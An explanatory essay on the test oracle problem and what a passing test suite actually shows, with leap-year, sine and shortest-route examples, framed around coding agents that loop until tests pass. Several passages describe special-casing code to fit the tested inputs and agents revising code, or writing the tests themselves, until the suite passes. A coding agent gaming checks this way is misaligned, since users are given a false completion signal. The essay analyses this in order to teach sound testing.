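# The test oracle problem and passing tests as a sign that AI coding work is finished

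## What is a test oracle, and why do most programs lack a full one?

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is acceptable. It may be a person reading a printout, a table of expected values or another program. Every test needs one, because running a program produces an output but doesn't show whether that output is correct. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle. Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but for most programs nobody has a procedure that correctly judges every result.

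A specification is a formal or informal statement of what a program should do, whether a page of logic or two lines in an email. A test runs the program on some input, or takes it through a series of actions, and checks what happens. A test suite is a collection of tests, which Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write as a finite set of pairs (x, o), where x is the input or sequence of actions and o is the oracle that determines whether the outcome is acceptable. The suite passes when every oracle accepts.

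Coding agents have made the oracle problem an everyday one. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in the company's own agent, Codex. The model requests an action, such as running a command, and the output becomes part of its next input. This repeats until the model sends the user a message instead of requesting another action, which ends the turn. The loop itself does not require the work to be correct at that point.

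Users therefore add a check. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code, recommends one that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite or a build. The agent then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes, instead of stopping when the work looks done. A user can also install a script that prevents the agent from ending its turn before the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. In these setups, a passing suite becomes the completion signal, the event that an agent or its user takes to mean that the task is done. Sion and April point out that the agent has often written the tests too. How reliable the signal is depends on the oracles in the suite, which testing researchers were debating long before coding agents existed.

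### Programs whose output nobody can check

William Howden first used the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to the survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). In 1981 Howden wrote that testing requires an external mechanism for checking output. He said this mechanism could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or even informal descriptions of the design, in a passage reprinted in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (Michael Bolton, DevelopSense, 2015).

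*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) finds that researchers working on the theory of testing in the 1980s and early 1990s focused largely on the choice of inputs and implicitly assumed that an oracle existed.

Elaine Weyuker disputed that assumption in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, which dates from 1980 and appeared in a journal in 1982. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the right output is possible in principle but too difficult in practice. Anyone can still run such a program on as many inputs as they like, but they lack a practical way to tell whether the results are right. In the 1980 version, quoted in Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Weyuker wrote that it is "unusual" for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist".

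She described three classes. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has yet. If a mathematician writes a program to count the prime numbers below some enormous bound, there is no known count to check the result against. Other programs produce too much output to check in full. A tester could verify any single figure in a simulation's million-line printout, but verifying all of them would be impractical.

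The remaining class consists of programs whose tester misunderstands the task. Suppose a specification asks for the median of a list of salaries, but the tester thinks it asks for the mean. This tester has an oracle, but for a different program. It will reject correct code, and if the programmer made the same mistake, it will accept wrong code. Someone testing the prime-counting program knows that the answer is unverified, but this tester gets no such warning.

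### Calling a result wrong without knowing the right one

Testers can still catch some errors in a non-testable program, because recognising a wrong answer often takes less knowledge than producing the right one. In Weyuker's example, a program reports a company's total assets as $300, and a tester can reject that without knowing the true figure. Kaner similarly notes that few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can see that it is not 7,000,000.

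Her treatment of the sine function takes the idea further. Suppose that a program computes sin 42° and the tester has no table of sines. The tester does know two values from school geometry, sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° ≈ 0.7071. Between 0° and 90° the sine rises steadily, so sin 42° must lie between those two numbers. The lower bound can move up a good deal, because the sine curve bends downward over this range, and a curve of that shape lies above any straight line that joins two of its points. The line from 30° to 45° has covered 12 of its 15 degrees by 42°, or four fifths of the way, so its height there is

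0.5 + 0.8 × (0.7071 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6657.

Hence 0.6657 < sin 42° < 0.7071, and any output outside that range is wrong. For instance, if the programmer forgot to convert degrees to radians, the program returns about −0.92, which a tester can see is wrong.

A check of this kind is a partial oracle, which can reject some wrong results without determining the right one. If the reasoning behind the band is sound, any result the check rejects is wrong, but a result it accepts may be wrong too. For example, 0.68 lies inside the band, but the true value is about 0.6691. The $300 check works the same way with a much wider band, and it would accept a total that is wrong by ten per cent. A full oracle gives the right verdict on every behaviour of the program.

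### False passes and false rejections

Barr and colleagues formalise these ideas by dividing what happens in a test into stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, including configuration settings and database contents as well as the explicit input. A response is anything an observer can detect, such as the output, the running time, the state of the database afterwards or the power consumed. A test is a sequence of stimuli and responses, written as *a* in the formulas below.

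A test oracle *D* is a partial function from such sequences to true or false. "Partial" has its mathematical meaning here: for some sequences *D* may have no value at all, so that the oracle gives no verdict. Alongside *D* stands the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that has a value for every sequence and is always right. For a program that should square its input, and where only the output matters, *G* is easy to write down: it accepts the input 3 followed by the output 9, it rejects 3 followed by 10, and in general it accepts exactly those sequences in which the output equals the input times itself. Barr and colleagues say that the ground truth is unknown in all but the most trivial cases. They need it as a fixed point for two definitions:

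- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts really is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is right, the oracle accepts.

Where the oracle gives a verdict, soundness means that the tests never accept wrong behaviour (a false pass), and completeness means that they never reject correct behaviour (a false rejection). Kaner calls these errors a "miss" and a "false alarm".

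| | The behaviour is right | The behaviour is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle accepts | correct pass | false pass (the oracle is not sound) |
| The oracle rejects | false rejection (the oracle is not complete) | correct rejection |

Staats and colleagues describe a tester who expects the output 1⅓ from a program that returns 1.3334. If the application needs no greater precision, the program is correct, but a strict comparison rejects it. They also point out that an oracle checking only some of a program's outputs will miss any fault that appears only in the others. They judge that oracles in practice are "rarely sound", and they regard false rejections as flaws in oracles meant to be complete.

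In the technical sense, an oracle is "complete" if it never rejects correct behaviour, even if it also accepts incorrect behaviour. An oracle that accepts every behaviour of every program is therefore complete but useless. Staats and colleagues found that Gourlay's earlier and influential formal theory of testing permitted this oracle, because the theory required only that a correct program pass. Testers also use "complete" in its everyday sense. When Kaner writes that oracles are necessarily incomplete, he means that no oracle covers every aspect of a program's behaviour, which has more to do with false passes than with false rejections.

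The sine check shows how easily a partial oracle can become unsound. Inside the band, the tester does not know whether the output is right, so *D* should have no value there. An oracle built that way never passes a wrong output. But an automated test normally reports either a pass or a failure, and a check that finds nothing wrong counts as a pass. The test therefore treats "no verdict" as "true" and accepts 0.68 as the value of sin 42°.

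### Why the ground truth stays out of reach

A full oracle would have to agree with *G* everywhere, and Barr and colleagues state that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. Weyuker's classes account for part of the difficulty. Doug Hoffman added that nobody can fully specify the state of a computer before or after a test, which is a problem even for simple programs. Kaner credits Hoffman's 1998 conference paper with making practitioners take notice of the oracle problem.

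A program that adds 2 and 2 could return the expected 4 but take ten hours to do it. A tester who had thought of this could add a time limit, but the program might also leave rubbish in memory, delete a file or send something to the printer, and the list of things to check has no natural end. Kaner mentions that the technical description of one Hewlett-Packard laser printer is 8,506 lines long and documents 176 diagnostic commands, many with several parameters. Even if a tester tried to run all of them after each test, each diagnostic would change the state of the machine that the next one examines.

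Staats and colleagues use "specification" only for the true requirements of the software, an ideal that a written requirements document may capture badly. Testers have to work from that document or from a memory of what the customer wanted, and any error in either also ends up in the oracle.

Bolton goes further and doubts that correctness is the right standard. He argues that an outcome is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that people accept or reject software on other grounds. A calculator that displays the right sum in white digits on a white background is useless. A desktop clock that drifts by fractions of a second and resets itself every minute is almost never exactly right, but users don't mind. He defines an oracle as a means of recognising a problem during testing. His objection to correctness is a fair criticism of Howden's wording, but it has less force against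 the formal account, in which *G* determines whether behaviour is acceptable and responses include everything an observer can detect. On both views, any oracle a tester actually has can be wrong.

### Four sources of a verdict

Since *G* is unavailable, testers get their verdicts from whatever sources are available. Barr and colleagues sorted these sources into four groups and counted the publications on each from 1978 to 2012, 694 in all.

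| Kind of oracle | Where the verdict comes from | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification, or pieces of one, such as assertions (conditions that the program checks while it runs) | 317 |
| Derived | Other evidence about the program: its documentation, an earlier version, an independently written second program (a pseudo-oracle), or relations that should hold between several runs (metamorphic testing) | 245 |
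| Implicit | General knowledge that applies to nearly every program, for example that a crash is a fault | 76 |
| Human | A person, because no automatic oracle is available | 56 |

Implicit oracles take the least work to obtain, as they need neither a specification nor any knowledge of the subject. They still have exceptions, since a crash may be the desired outcome in a system built to find crashes. Nearly half of the publications concern formal specifications, and 8 per cent concern cases with no automatic oracle, yet Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles and must check results by hand.

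An ordinary unit test calls one small piece of a program and compares the result with an expected value. It falls into more than one of these groups, because the comparison is a specified oracle for one input, but somebody had to know the expected value to write it down. Barr and colleagues count this as part of the human oracle cost, which covers both writing oracles and judging outcomes.

They also mention, as a philosophical possibility, that a human oracle could be both sound and complete if correctness is whatever the responsible person judges it to be. Nobody working under a deadline judges that reliably, and a person cannot look at every result. But people bring expectations to a test that nobody wrote into it, and a coding agent's user gives up some of that when a test suite takes over the checking. Anthropic describes the change as a gain in convenience, because without a check that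 the agent can run, the user has to notice every mistake. Kaner's example of an addition that takes ten hours shows what can be lost. Most people testing by hand would notice that something was wrong, while an automated test that compares only the output would accept the 4, and so would a human tester who followed a detailed script to the letter.

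## What does a passing test suite show?

A program that passes its test suite may still be wrong, either on untested inputs or on tested inputs where the oracle accepted an incorrect output. Adding tests reduces the number of untested inputs but doesn't correct the oracle's errors.

### Inputs that nobody tried

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He drew this conclusion from a hardware example. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications (about 18 million billion), at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because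 nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

A tester who treats a multiplier circuit as a black box can only test a sample of its inputs, and Dijkstra warned that whole classes of critical multiplications may go untested. He wanted programmers to structure their programs so that they could demonstrate correctness by reasoning about how the programs work inside. This becomes more urgent as programs grow. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *p*ᴺ. For 100 functions that are each 99 per cent likely to be correct, that is about 37 per cent.

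A programmer can prove a function correct by testing every input if the set of inputs is finite, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A programmer could also test a date function on every date within 10,000 years of today and claim that it is correct for that range. That is about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can test quickly. Finding the right answer for each date, to compare with the function's output, is harder.

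A smaller date problem shows how little a few passes settle. Suppose a programmer has to write a function that returns "yes" for leap years and "no" for other years. The specification is the rule of the Gregorian calendar: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The suite tests 2023, 2024 and 2000, with the correct expected answers no, yes and yes. At least three quite different programs pass it:

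| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 (untested) | 2028 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gregorian rule | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Divisible by 4" | no | yes | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Lookup: "yes" for 2024 and 2000 only | no | yes | yes | no | no (wrong) |

The divisible-by-4 program is wrong on three years in every 400. The lookup is wrong on almost a quarter of all years, because it misses every leap year except the two it contains. It gets 1900 right by luck. The lookup is an example of special-casing, meaning code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them.

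Tests for 1900 and 2028 would expose both programs, but other wrong programs would pass the longer suite. Weyuker pointed out that infinitely many wrong programs agree with the right one on any set of inputs that leaves out at least one. Adding a line that reverses the correct program's answer for one untested year produces such a program.

This assumes that the expected answers are right. Suppose the tester believes that 1900 was a leap year and adds it to the suite with the answer yes. The correct program fails, and the divisible-by-4 program passes all four tests. A coding agent told to work until this suite passes would have to replace correct code with wrong code. Staats and colleagues cite the conventional wisdom that a pass at least means the program is correct for the tests that ran, and point out that this holds only if the oracle is sound.

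### What it takes to generalise from a few tests

Anyone who concludes from a few passing tests that a function works for every year is assuming something about the years that weren't tested. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, treats this inference from finitely many inputs to infinitely many as the central problem of the field and credits Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand with identifying it.

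One such hypothesis is uniformity. The tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that the program handles each group either entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly, so that one test per group is enough. The leap-year rule suggests four groups:

- years not divisible by 4, such as 2023
- years divisible by 4 but not by 100, such as 2024
- years divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900
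- years divisible by 400, such as 2000

The original suite has no test from the group that contains 1900. If a correct test for that year were added, passing all four tests would prove the function correct, provided that it gives the same answer for every year in a group. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400 must do this. A function that just looks up the four tested years would also pass, though it doesn't treat each group uniformly. Passing the tests therefore can't establish uniformity, so someone has to read the code or have good reason to trust the way it was written.

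Bougé therefore regards testing as a special kind of proof that combines the test results with the hypothesis. On his reading of Dijkstra's remark, a theory of testing should concentrate on what successes mean, because a failure already shows that the program is incorrect.

### How low a failure rate can passing tests support?

A tester can also estimate how often the program fails instead of trying to prove it correct. Passing tests provide evidence about the failure rate, and the calculation is short.

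Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on one input drawn at random from real use. It passes one such test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 event, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

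A program with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all *n* tests. If it passes them all, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent at that confidence takes 300 passing tests, and showing one below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. Even 0.1 per cent may be a poor result, since a function called a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times daily at that rate.

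A Bayesian analysis of the same evidence starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) give the formulas in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency. If the tester first treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected failure probability after *T* runs without a failure is 1/(*T* + 2). For 300 runs that is about 0.33 per cent, which is lower than the 1 per cent above because it is an average and not an upper bound. On the same starting assumption, the chance that the next 300 runs also pass is 301/601, or about one half.

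These calculations depend on how the program is used, because the same code can fail at different rates for different users. Strigini and Littlewood define statistical testing as testing on cases drawn at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. If a tester draws years uniformly at random from a 400-year cycle, the divisible-by-4 program fails on an average of 0.75 per cent of them and has about a 10 per cent chance of passing 300 such tests. In an appointment calendar it would never fail before 2100, because every fourth year from 1904 to 2096 is a leap year. In a program for family historians it would fail on every question about 1900.

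### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In some applications the required failure rate is so low that no feasible number of passing tests could show that a system meets it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failure on a 10-hour mission must be one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Under the model above, in which each input has the same failure probability, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy of the system until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. The 3/*n* bound requires even more testing, about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without any failure.

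Butler and Finelli also considered whether repairing the program during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. By extending a trend fitted to these figures, they estimated that the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in the process rarely cause failures.

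In the one favourable case they found, a system receives one input a day, testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, and testing takes about 1.3 years. But they note that the tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Faster computers have since made very long test runs more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their work from the early 1990s and accept that this has shifted the limits. They argue that other doubts then become more important, including whether the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the oracle can be fully trusted. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since what can feasibly be claimed depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence.

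If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the suite detects failures at a rate of *p*/2, so 300 passes support only *p* < 2 per cent. If the oracle always misses one particular kind of failure, the tester learns nothing about that kind, however many tests pass.

### Why the bound does not apply to ordinary suites

The 3/*n* bound rests on four assumptions, and an ordinary suite of unit tests usually breaks at least two of them.

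The tests must be independent random draws, but programmers choose theirs by hand, often several that exercise the same few lines of code. Two hundred variations on one easy case may provide little more evidence than one test.

Random test inputs must also match the distribution of inputs in real use. Programmers tend to pick boundary values and awkward cases instead, which is sensible if the aim is to find faults. A tester who knows the calendar will include 1900 and, with that one test, catch a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, while 300 random years miss the fault about one time in ten. But the tester can't estimate from hand-picked cases what proportion of users will meet a failure.

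A passing test suite is evidence that the code works only if the tests' verdicts are correct, and how often they are varies from suite to suite. Expected values worked out from the specification can be very reliable. If a programmer ran the code and copied its output into the test, the test will accept that output even if it is wrong.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody wrote the program to fit the tests. It treats the program as fixed before the tester draws the inputs, so that each test is a new chance for it to fail. The lookup table for leap years was built from the suite, so it is certain to pass, whatever its failure rate on other years. A similar table built from a suite of 300 years would pass that suite too. The assumption also fails when a coding agent revises its code until the suite passes. Most such code is nothing like a lookup table, but its passes no longer justify the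 3/*n* bound, and each further attempt weakens them as evidence.

### Coverage and planted faults

Without a failure rate, programmers need another way to judge a suite. The most common measure is code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts the statements that run. Branch coverage counts how many of the possible outcomes the tests produce at each point where the program can take one of two paths.

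Coverage measures only code that exists, so a correct leap-year program can score lower than a wrong one. Suppose the correct version asks whether the year is divisible by 4, then if necessary by 100, then if necessary by 400, which gives six possible outcomes. The tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 produce five of them, so branch coverage is 83 per cent. The missing outcome is the one for 1900, which shows which test to add. The divisible-by-4 program asks one question, and the suite produces both outcomes. The same is true of the lookup if it asks only whether the year is on its list. Both wrong programs therefore score 100 per cent, because the century rule is missing from their code and so adds no branches to test.

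Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested the value of coverage on a larger scale in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They generated 31,000 test suites for five large programs, measured each suite's coverage and counted how many planted faults it caught. Larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, but among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault finding was only low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage did no better than simple ones. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but is a poor target for a suite to meet. The result depends on planted faults being a fair substitute for real ones.

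Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting faults in the program and checking whether the tests catch them. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described it in 1978. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed comparison. It then runs the suite on each mutant, which counts as caught if at least one test fails. The score is the share of mutants caught, excluding any that behave the same as the original, since no test could catch them.

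Here are three mutants of the correct leap-year program. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the test for 2024 fail. Returning "no" for years divisible by 400 makes the test for 2000 fail. But returning "yes" for the other century years makes no test fail, so this mutant survives. It behaves like the divisible-by-4 program, and a tester who investigates it will find that the suite has no test for 1900.

Mutation testing is more demanding than coverage because the tests have to fail when the code is changed. A suite that runs every line but checks no results can reach full coverage, but it will catch only the mutants that crash or never finish. However, a suite can catch every mutant tested even when the original program is wrong. In the divisible-by-4 program, a test fails if the 4 is changed to a 3 or a 5, or if the two answers are swapped, but the original program still gives the wrong answer for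 1900.

Bougé's description of the method helps explain this. The tester considers a neighbourhood of possible programs around the one at hand, treating the actual program as only approximately known. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward similarly assumed that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. Where that is true, small changes to a program resemble the mistakes programmers make. The lookup table is not close to the Gregorian rule, so the assumption does not protect against it.

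### Measures of a suite depend on its verdicts

Every coverage figure is open to Weyuker's objection that it presupposes somebody correctly judged the output of each test. If the tester cannot do that, running 100 per cent of the branches is little evidence that the program is right.

Staats and colleagues give an example in which changing the oracle reverses which of two test suites is more likely to detect a fault. A program should read a number at each step and output the number from the step before, starting with 0, but it mistakenly doubles each number before storing it. The possible inputs are the 100 integers from −49 to 50. One suite contains all 100 one-step tests, each of which executes every line, including the faulty one. The other contains a single two-step test with randomly chosen inputs. The table shows the probability that each suite detects the fault when the oracle checks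 only the output and when it also checks the stored value.

| Suite | Oracle checks the output | Oracle checks the output and the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The doubled number reaches the output only at the second step, so 100 one-step tests that check only the output can never catch the fault. The two-step test misses it only if the first input is 0, which doubling doesn't change. If the oracle also checks the stored value, the 100 one-step tests are certain to find the fault, which makes them the slightly better suite. Staats and colleagues conclude that comparisons between coverage criteria hold only for a fixed oracle.

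When the verdicts are wrong, a high score can make things worse. If the tester who believes that 1900 was a leap year decides the verdicts, the divisible-by-4 program passes all four tests, with 100 per cent branch coverage and all three mutants caught, while the correct program fails.

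## What can be used when there is no full oracle?

Testers who don't know what a program should output can often compare its output with another, such as that of a second program, an earlier version, or the same program on a related input. Nobody has to work out an expected value for each test, so a computer can make millions of these comparisons. But each method misses some faults, and most can also reject correct programs.

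### Comparing two programs

A pseudo-oracle is an independently written counterpart to the program under test. The tester runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed it for non-testable programs. The counterpart can be written by a different team or in a different programming language. Differential testing makes the same comparison on many inputs, often between existing programs, such as two compilers for one language. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) calls the method N-version testing and notes that the second program needs to share only some of the first one's functions, if the test inputs exercise the shared part.

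Suppose one programmer implements the full Gregorian leap-year rule and another implements "divisible by 4". Comparing the programs over the years 1 to 4000 finds 30 disagreements, without anyone needing to know the right answer for any year. But a disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong, and someone still has to consult the calendar rule to find out which. If both programmers forget the century rule, which can happen even when they work separately, all 4,000 comparisons pass.

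Adding more programs doesn't remove this problem. In N-version programming, a system runs several versions of a program side by side and uses the output that most of them agree on. If two of three leap-year programs omit the century rule, the system wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

The comparison can also reject correct code when the specification leaves a choice open. Two route planners may return different routes of equal length, so the tester has to compare lengths instead of routes. Because the method compares only outputs, it misses faulty calculations that happen to produce the right output on the tested inputs. Patel and Hierons note that testers need information from inside the program to find those faults.

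### Treating the old version as right

Programmers who change an existing program can compare it with the previous version. Regression testing checks that a change has not broken what worked before, and Barr and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes the previous version is a valid oracle for existing functionality.

Suppose the first version of a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and somebody records its answers for 1896, 1900 and 1904 as the expected values. All three are recorded as leap years, although 1900 was not one. A later version that corrects the fault will fail the test for 1900, while one that keeps it will pass all three tests. Passing therefore shows that the program still gives the same answers for those years, which is useful if the old answers were right.

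Barr and colleagues distinguish changes by what they do to the oracle. If a programmer repairs a fault without changing what the program should do, the oracle for the old version remains valid. If the programmer adds a feature, the oracle needs new verdicts alongside the old ones. But if the requirements change, some old verdicts become wrong and the new oracle has to override them. A failing regression test doesn't indicate whether the change caused damage or did what the customer asked, so someone who knows the current requirements has to decide. (The recorded "yes" for 1900 was wrong from the start, so it needs correcting whatever the requirements are.)

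Some tools derive checks from the old program automatically. Daikon, for example, starts with possible rules about a program's variables, runs the program on test inputs and keeps the rules that no run violated. If those inputs are 2000, 2023 and 2024, Daikon may keep the rule "the year is at least 2000", and a test that enforces it will reject a correct run on 1900. People can remove such rules, but not reliably. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon inferred.

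### Checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing works without a second program or an old version. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually do nothing more with a test that passes, and proposed using it to construct further tests. The tester identifies a metamorphic relation, a property that should connect the inputs and outputs of two or more runs. After running a source test, the tester uses the relation to construct a follow-up test, runs it and checks whether the two outputs satisfy the relation.

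The usual illustration is the sine function, for which sin *x* = sin(180° − *x*). *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3° and 0.8402 for the follow-up input, 180° − 57.3° = 122.7°. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong. The geometric argument for sin 42° would not have revealed the error, because at 57.3° it gives a range of about 0.8374 to 0.8660, which contains both results.

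The output of a program that finds the shortest route through a road network is hard to check, because on a large map nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists. Chen, Cheung and Yiu suggested running the program again with the start and destination swapped. If every road runs in both directions, the shortest distance must stay the same.

Consider three towns, with 1 km of road between A and B, 4 km between A and C, and 6 km between B and C. A correct program can work as follows:

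1. Record the length of the direct road from the start to every other town.
2. Move to the nearest town not yet visited. If it is the destination, return its recorded distance.
3. Otherwise, check whether going through this town gives a shorter way to any unvisited town. If so, record the shorter distance. Then go back to step 2.

To find the shortest distance from A to C, the program first records 1 km for B and 4 km for C. It then finds that the route to C through B is 1 + 6 = 7 km, which is longer, so it returns 4 km.

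The 1998 paper describes a faulty program that omits the comparison in step 3 and always records the new distance. From A to C, the program replaces 4 km with 7 km and returns 7 km. From C to A, it records 4 km for A and 6 km for B, moves to A, the destination, and returns 4 km. The swap reveals the fault because the two distances should be equal.

Another faulty program ignores routes through other towns and returns the length of the direct road. From B to C it returns 6 km, although the route through A is 5 km. It makes the same mistake from C to B, so swapping the start and destination doesn't expose it.

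| Program | A to C | C to A | B to C | C to B | Does the swap expose a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | no |
| Always records the new distance | 7 (wrong) | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes, on A and C |
| Direct road only | 4 | 4 | 6 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) | no |

The choice of source test also matters. A tester who tried only B and C would have accepted the program that always records the new distance, because it gets that pair right in both directions.

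The direct-road program fails another relation, which requires that the distance from B to C be no more than the distance from B to A plus the distance from A to C. The program returns 6 for B to C, but its distances through A add up to 1 + 4 = 5. However, a program that doubles every correct distance satisfies both relations, and so does one that always returns 0. Either would fail an ordinary test with one known nonzero distance. Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but usually not sufficient, which is why Chen, Kuo and colleagues recommend combining random inputs with inputs whose answers are known.

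They also report that some relations can expose a fault more often than others. Their faulty sine program gave correct answers for 0°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°, the values a tester is most likely to know. They checked ten relations from each of these five passing tests, and 25 of the 50 checks exposed the fault. One relation exposed it from all five starting values, but two never did, including the rule that adding 360° leaves the sine unchanged.

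In another experiment, they ran 1,000 random pairs of tests on each of 21 faulty shortest-route programs. Swapping the start and the destination, which looks like the simplest relation, revealed the most failures, more than relations that renumber the points on the map. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how much the second run differs from the first. After renumbering, the program searches the same roads in much the same order and tends to repeat its mistake, whereas a swap makes it search from the other end.

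### How widely metamorphic testing has worked

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 119 papers from 1998 to 2015. These papers applied the technique in more than a dozen areas and reported about 295 real faults in 36 programs, 23 of them commercial or open-source. Only 4 per cent of the papers about applications concerned numerical programs, although most textbook examples are numerical.

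Le and colleagues tested C compilers by running a program on chosen inputs and deleting the code that never ran. The shortened program should behave like the original on those inputs, so any difference between the compiled programs points to a compiler bug. They found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. NASA testers could not check the results of searches in a huge database of mission telemetry, so they wrote the same query in several equivalent ways, compared the results and found several problems.

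A few metamorphic relations may be enough to replace a full oracle. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, had students devise relations for five programs. According to Segura and colleagues' summary, three to six varied relations found about as many faults as an oracle that compared each output with the expected one. All five programs implemented algorithms, which tend to have clear mathematical properties. Relations are harder to devise for a program that formats invoices or applies a company's refund policy.

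Finding metamorphic relations is still mostly manual work and requires detailed knowledge of the program's subject. Segura and colleagues reported that automatic methods were largely limited to numerical programs, and that researchers gave conflicting advice on choosing good relations. One automatic method runs the program many times and looks for equations that its outputs satisfy. An expert must then confirm the equations, because a faulty program can consistently satisfy false ones. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) offers testers prompts for finding relations, but leaves automating the steps that need human observation and intervention to future work.

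A relation can also be false. Sines that a computer calculates for *x* and 180° − *x* may differ in the last decimal place because of rounding, so the tester has to decide how large a difference to allow. The problem is harder with software that answers questions in ordinary language. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of requiring the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, which is sometimes wrong because a small change of wording can legitimately change the answer. A relation that is too strict rejects correct output, and one that is too loose misses failures. According to the survey, this problem is more serious when language models write the relations.

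### Testing a stated property on generated inputs

Property-based testing uses a tool to generate inputs and checks whether the program follows a rule it should always obey. The rule may cover a single run, and the tester doesn't need an earlier passing test to start from.

Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the number. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a faulty version that skips one element too many whenever it moves to the right. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6 but reports that 18 and 40 are absent. A tester can expose this bug without thinking to search for 18 or 40. They state the property that searching any sorted list of distinct numbers for the number at position *k* must return *k*, and the tool generates lists and tries every position.

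This property covers only numbers that are in the list, so a function that returns the nearest position for a missing number, instead of reporting that it is absent, would satisfy it. The tester can add a second property, that any position the function returns must contain the number it searched for. Together, the two properties determine the right output for every input, so for this small function they come close to a full oracle. A faulty function could still satisfy both by writing the missing number into the list and then returning its position. Chen, Cheung and Yiu considered overwriting faults of this kind and proposed separate tests for them.

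The inputs the tool generates matter as much as the property. If it picks search numbers at random from a billion possibilities, almost none will be in a seven-element list, so a property about numbers in the list will rarely apply and the tests will pass without checking much.

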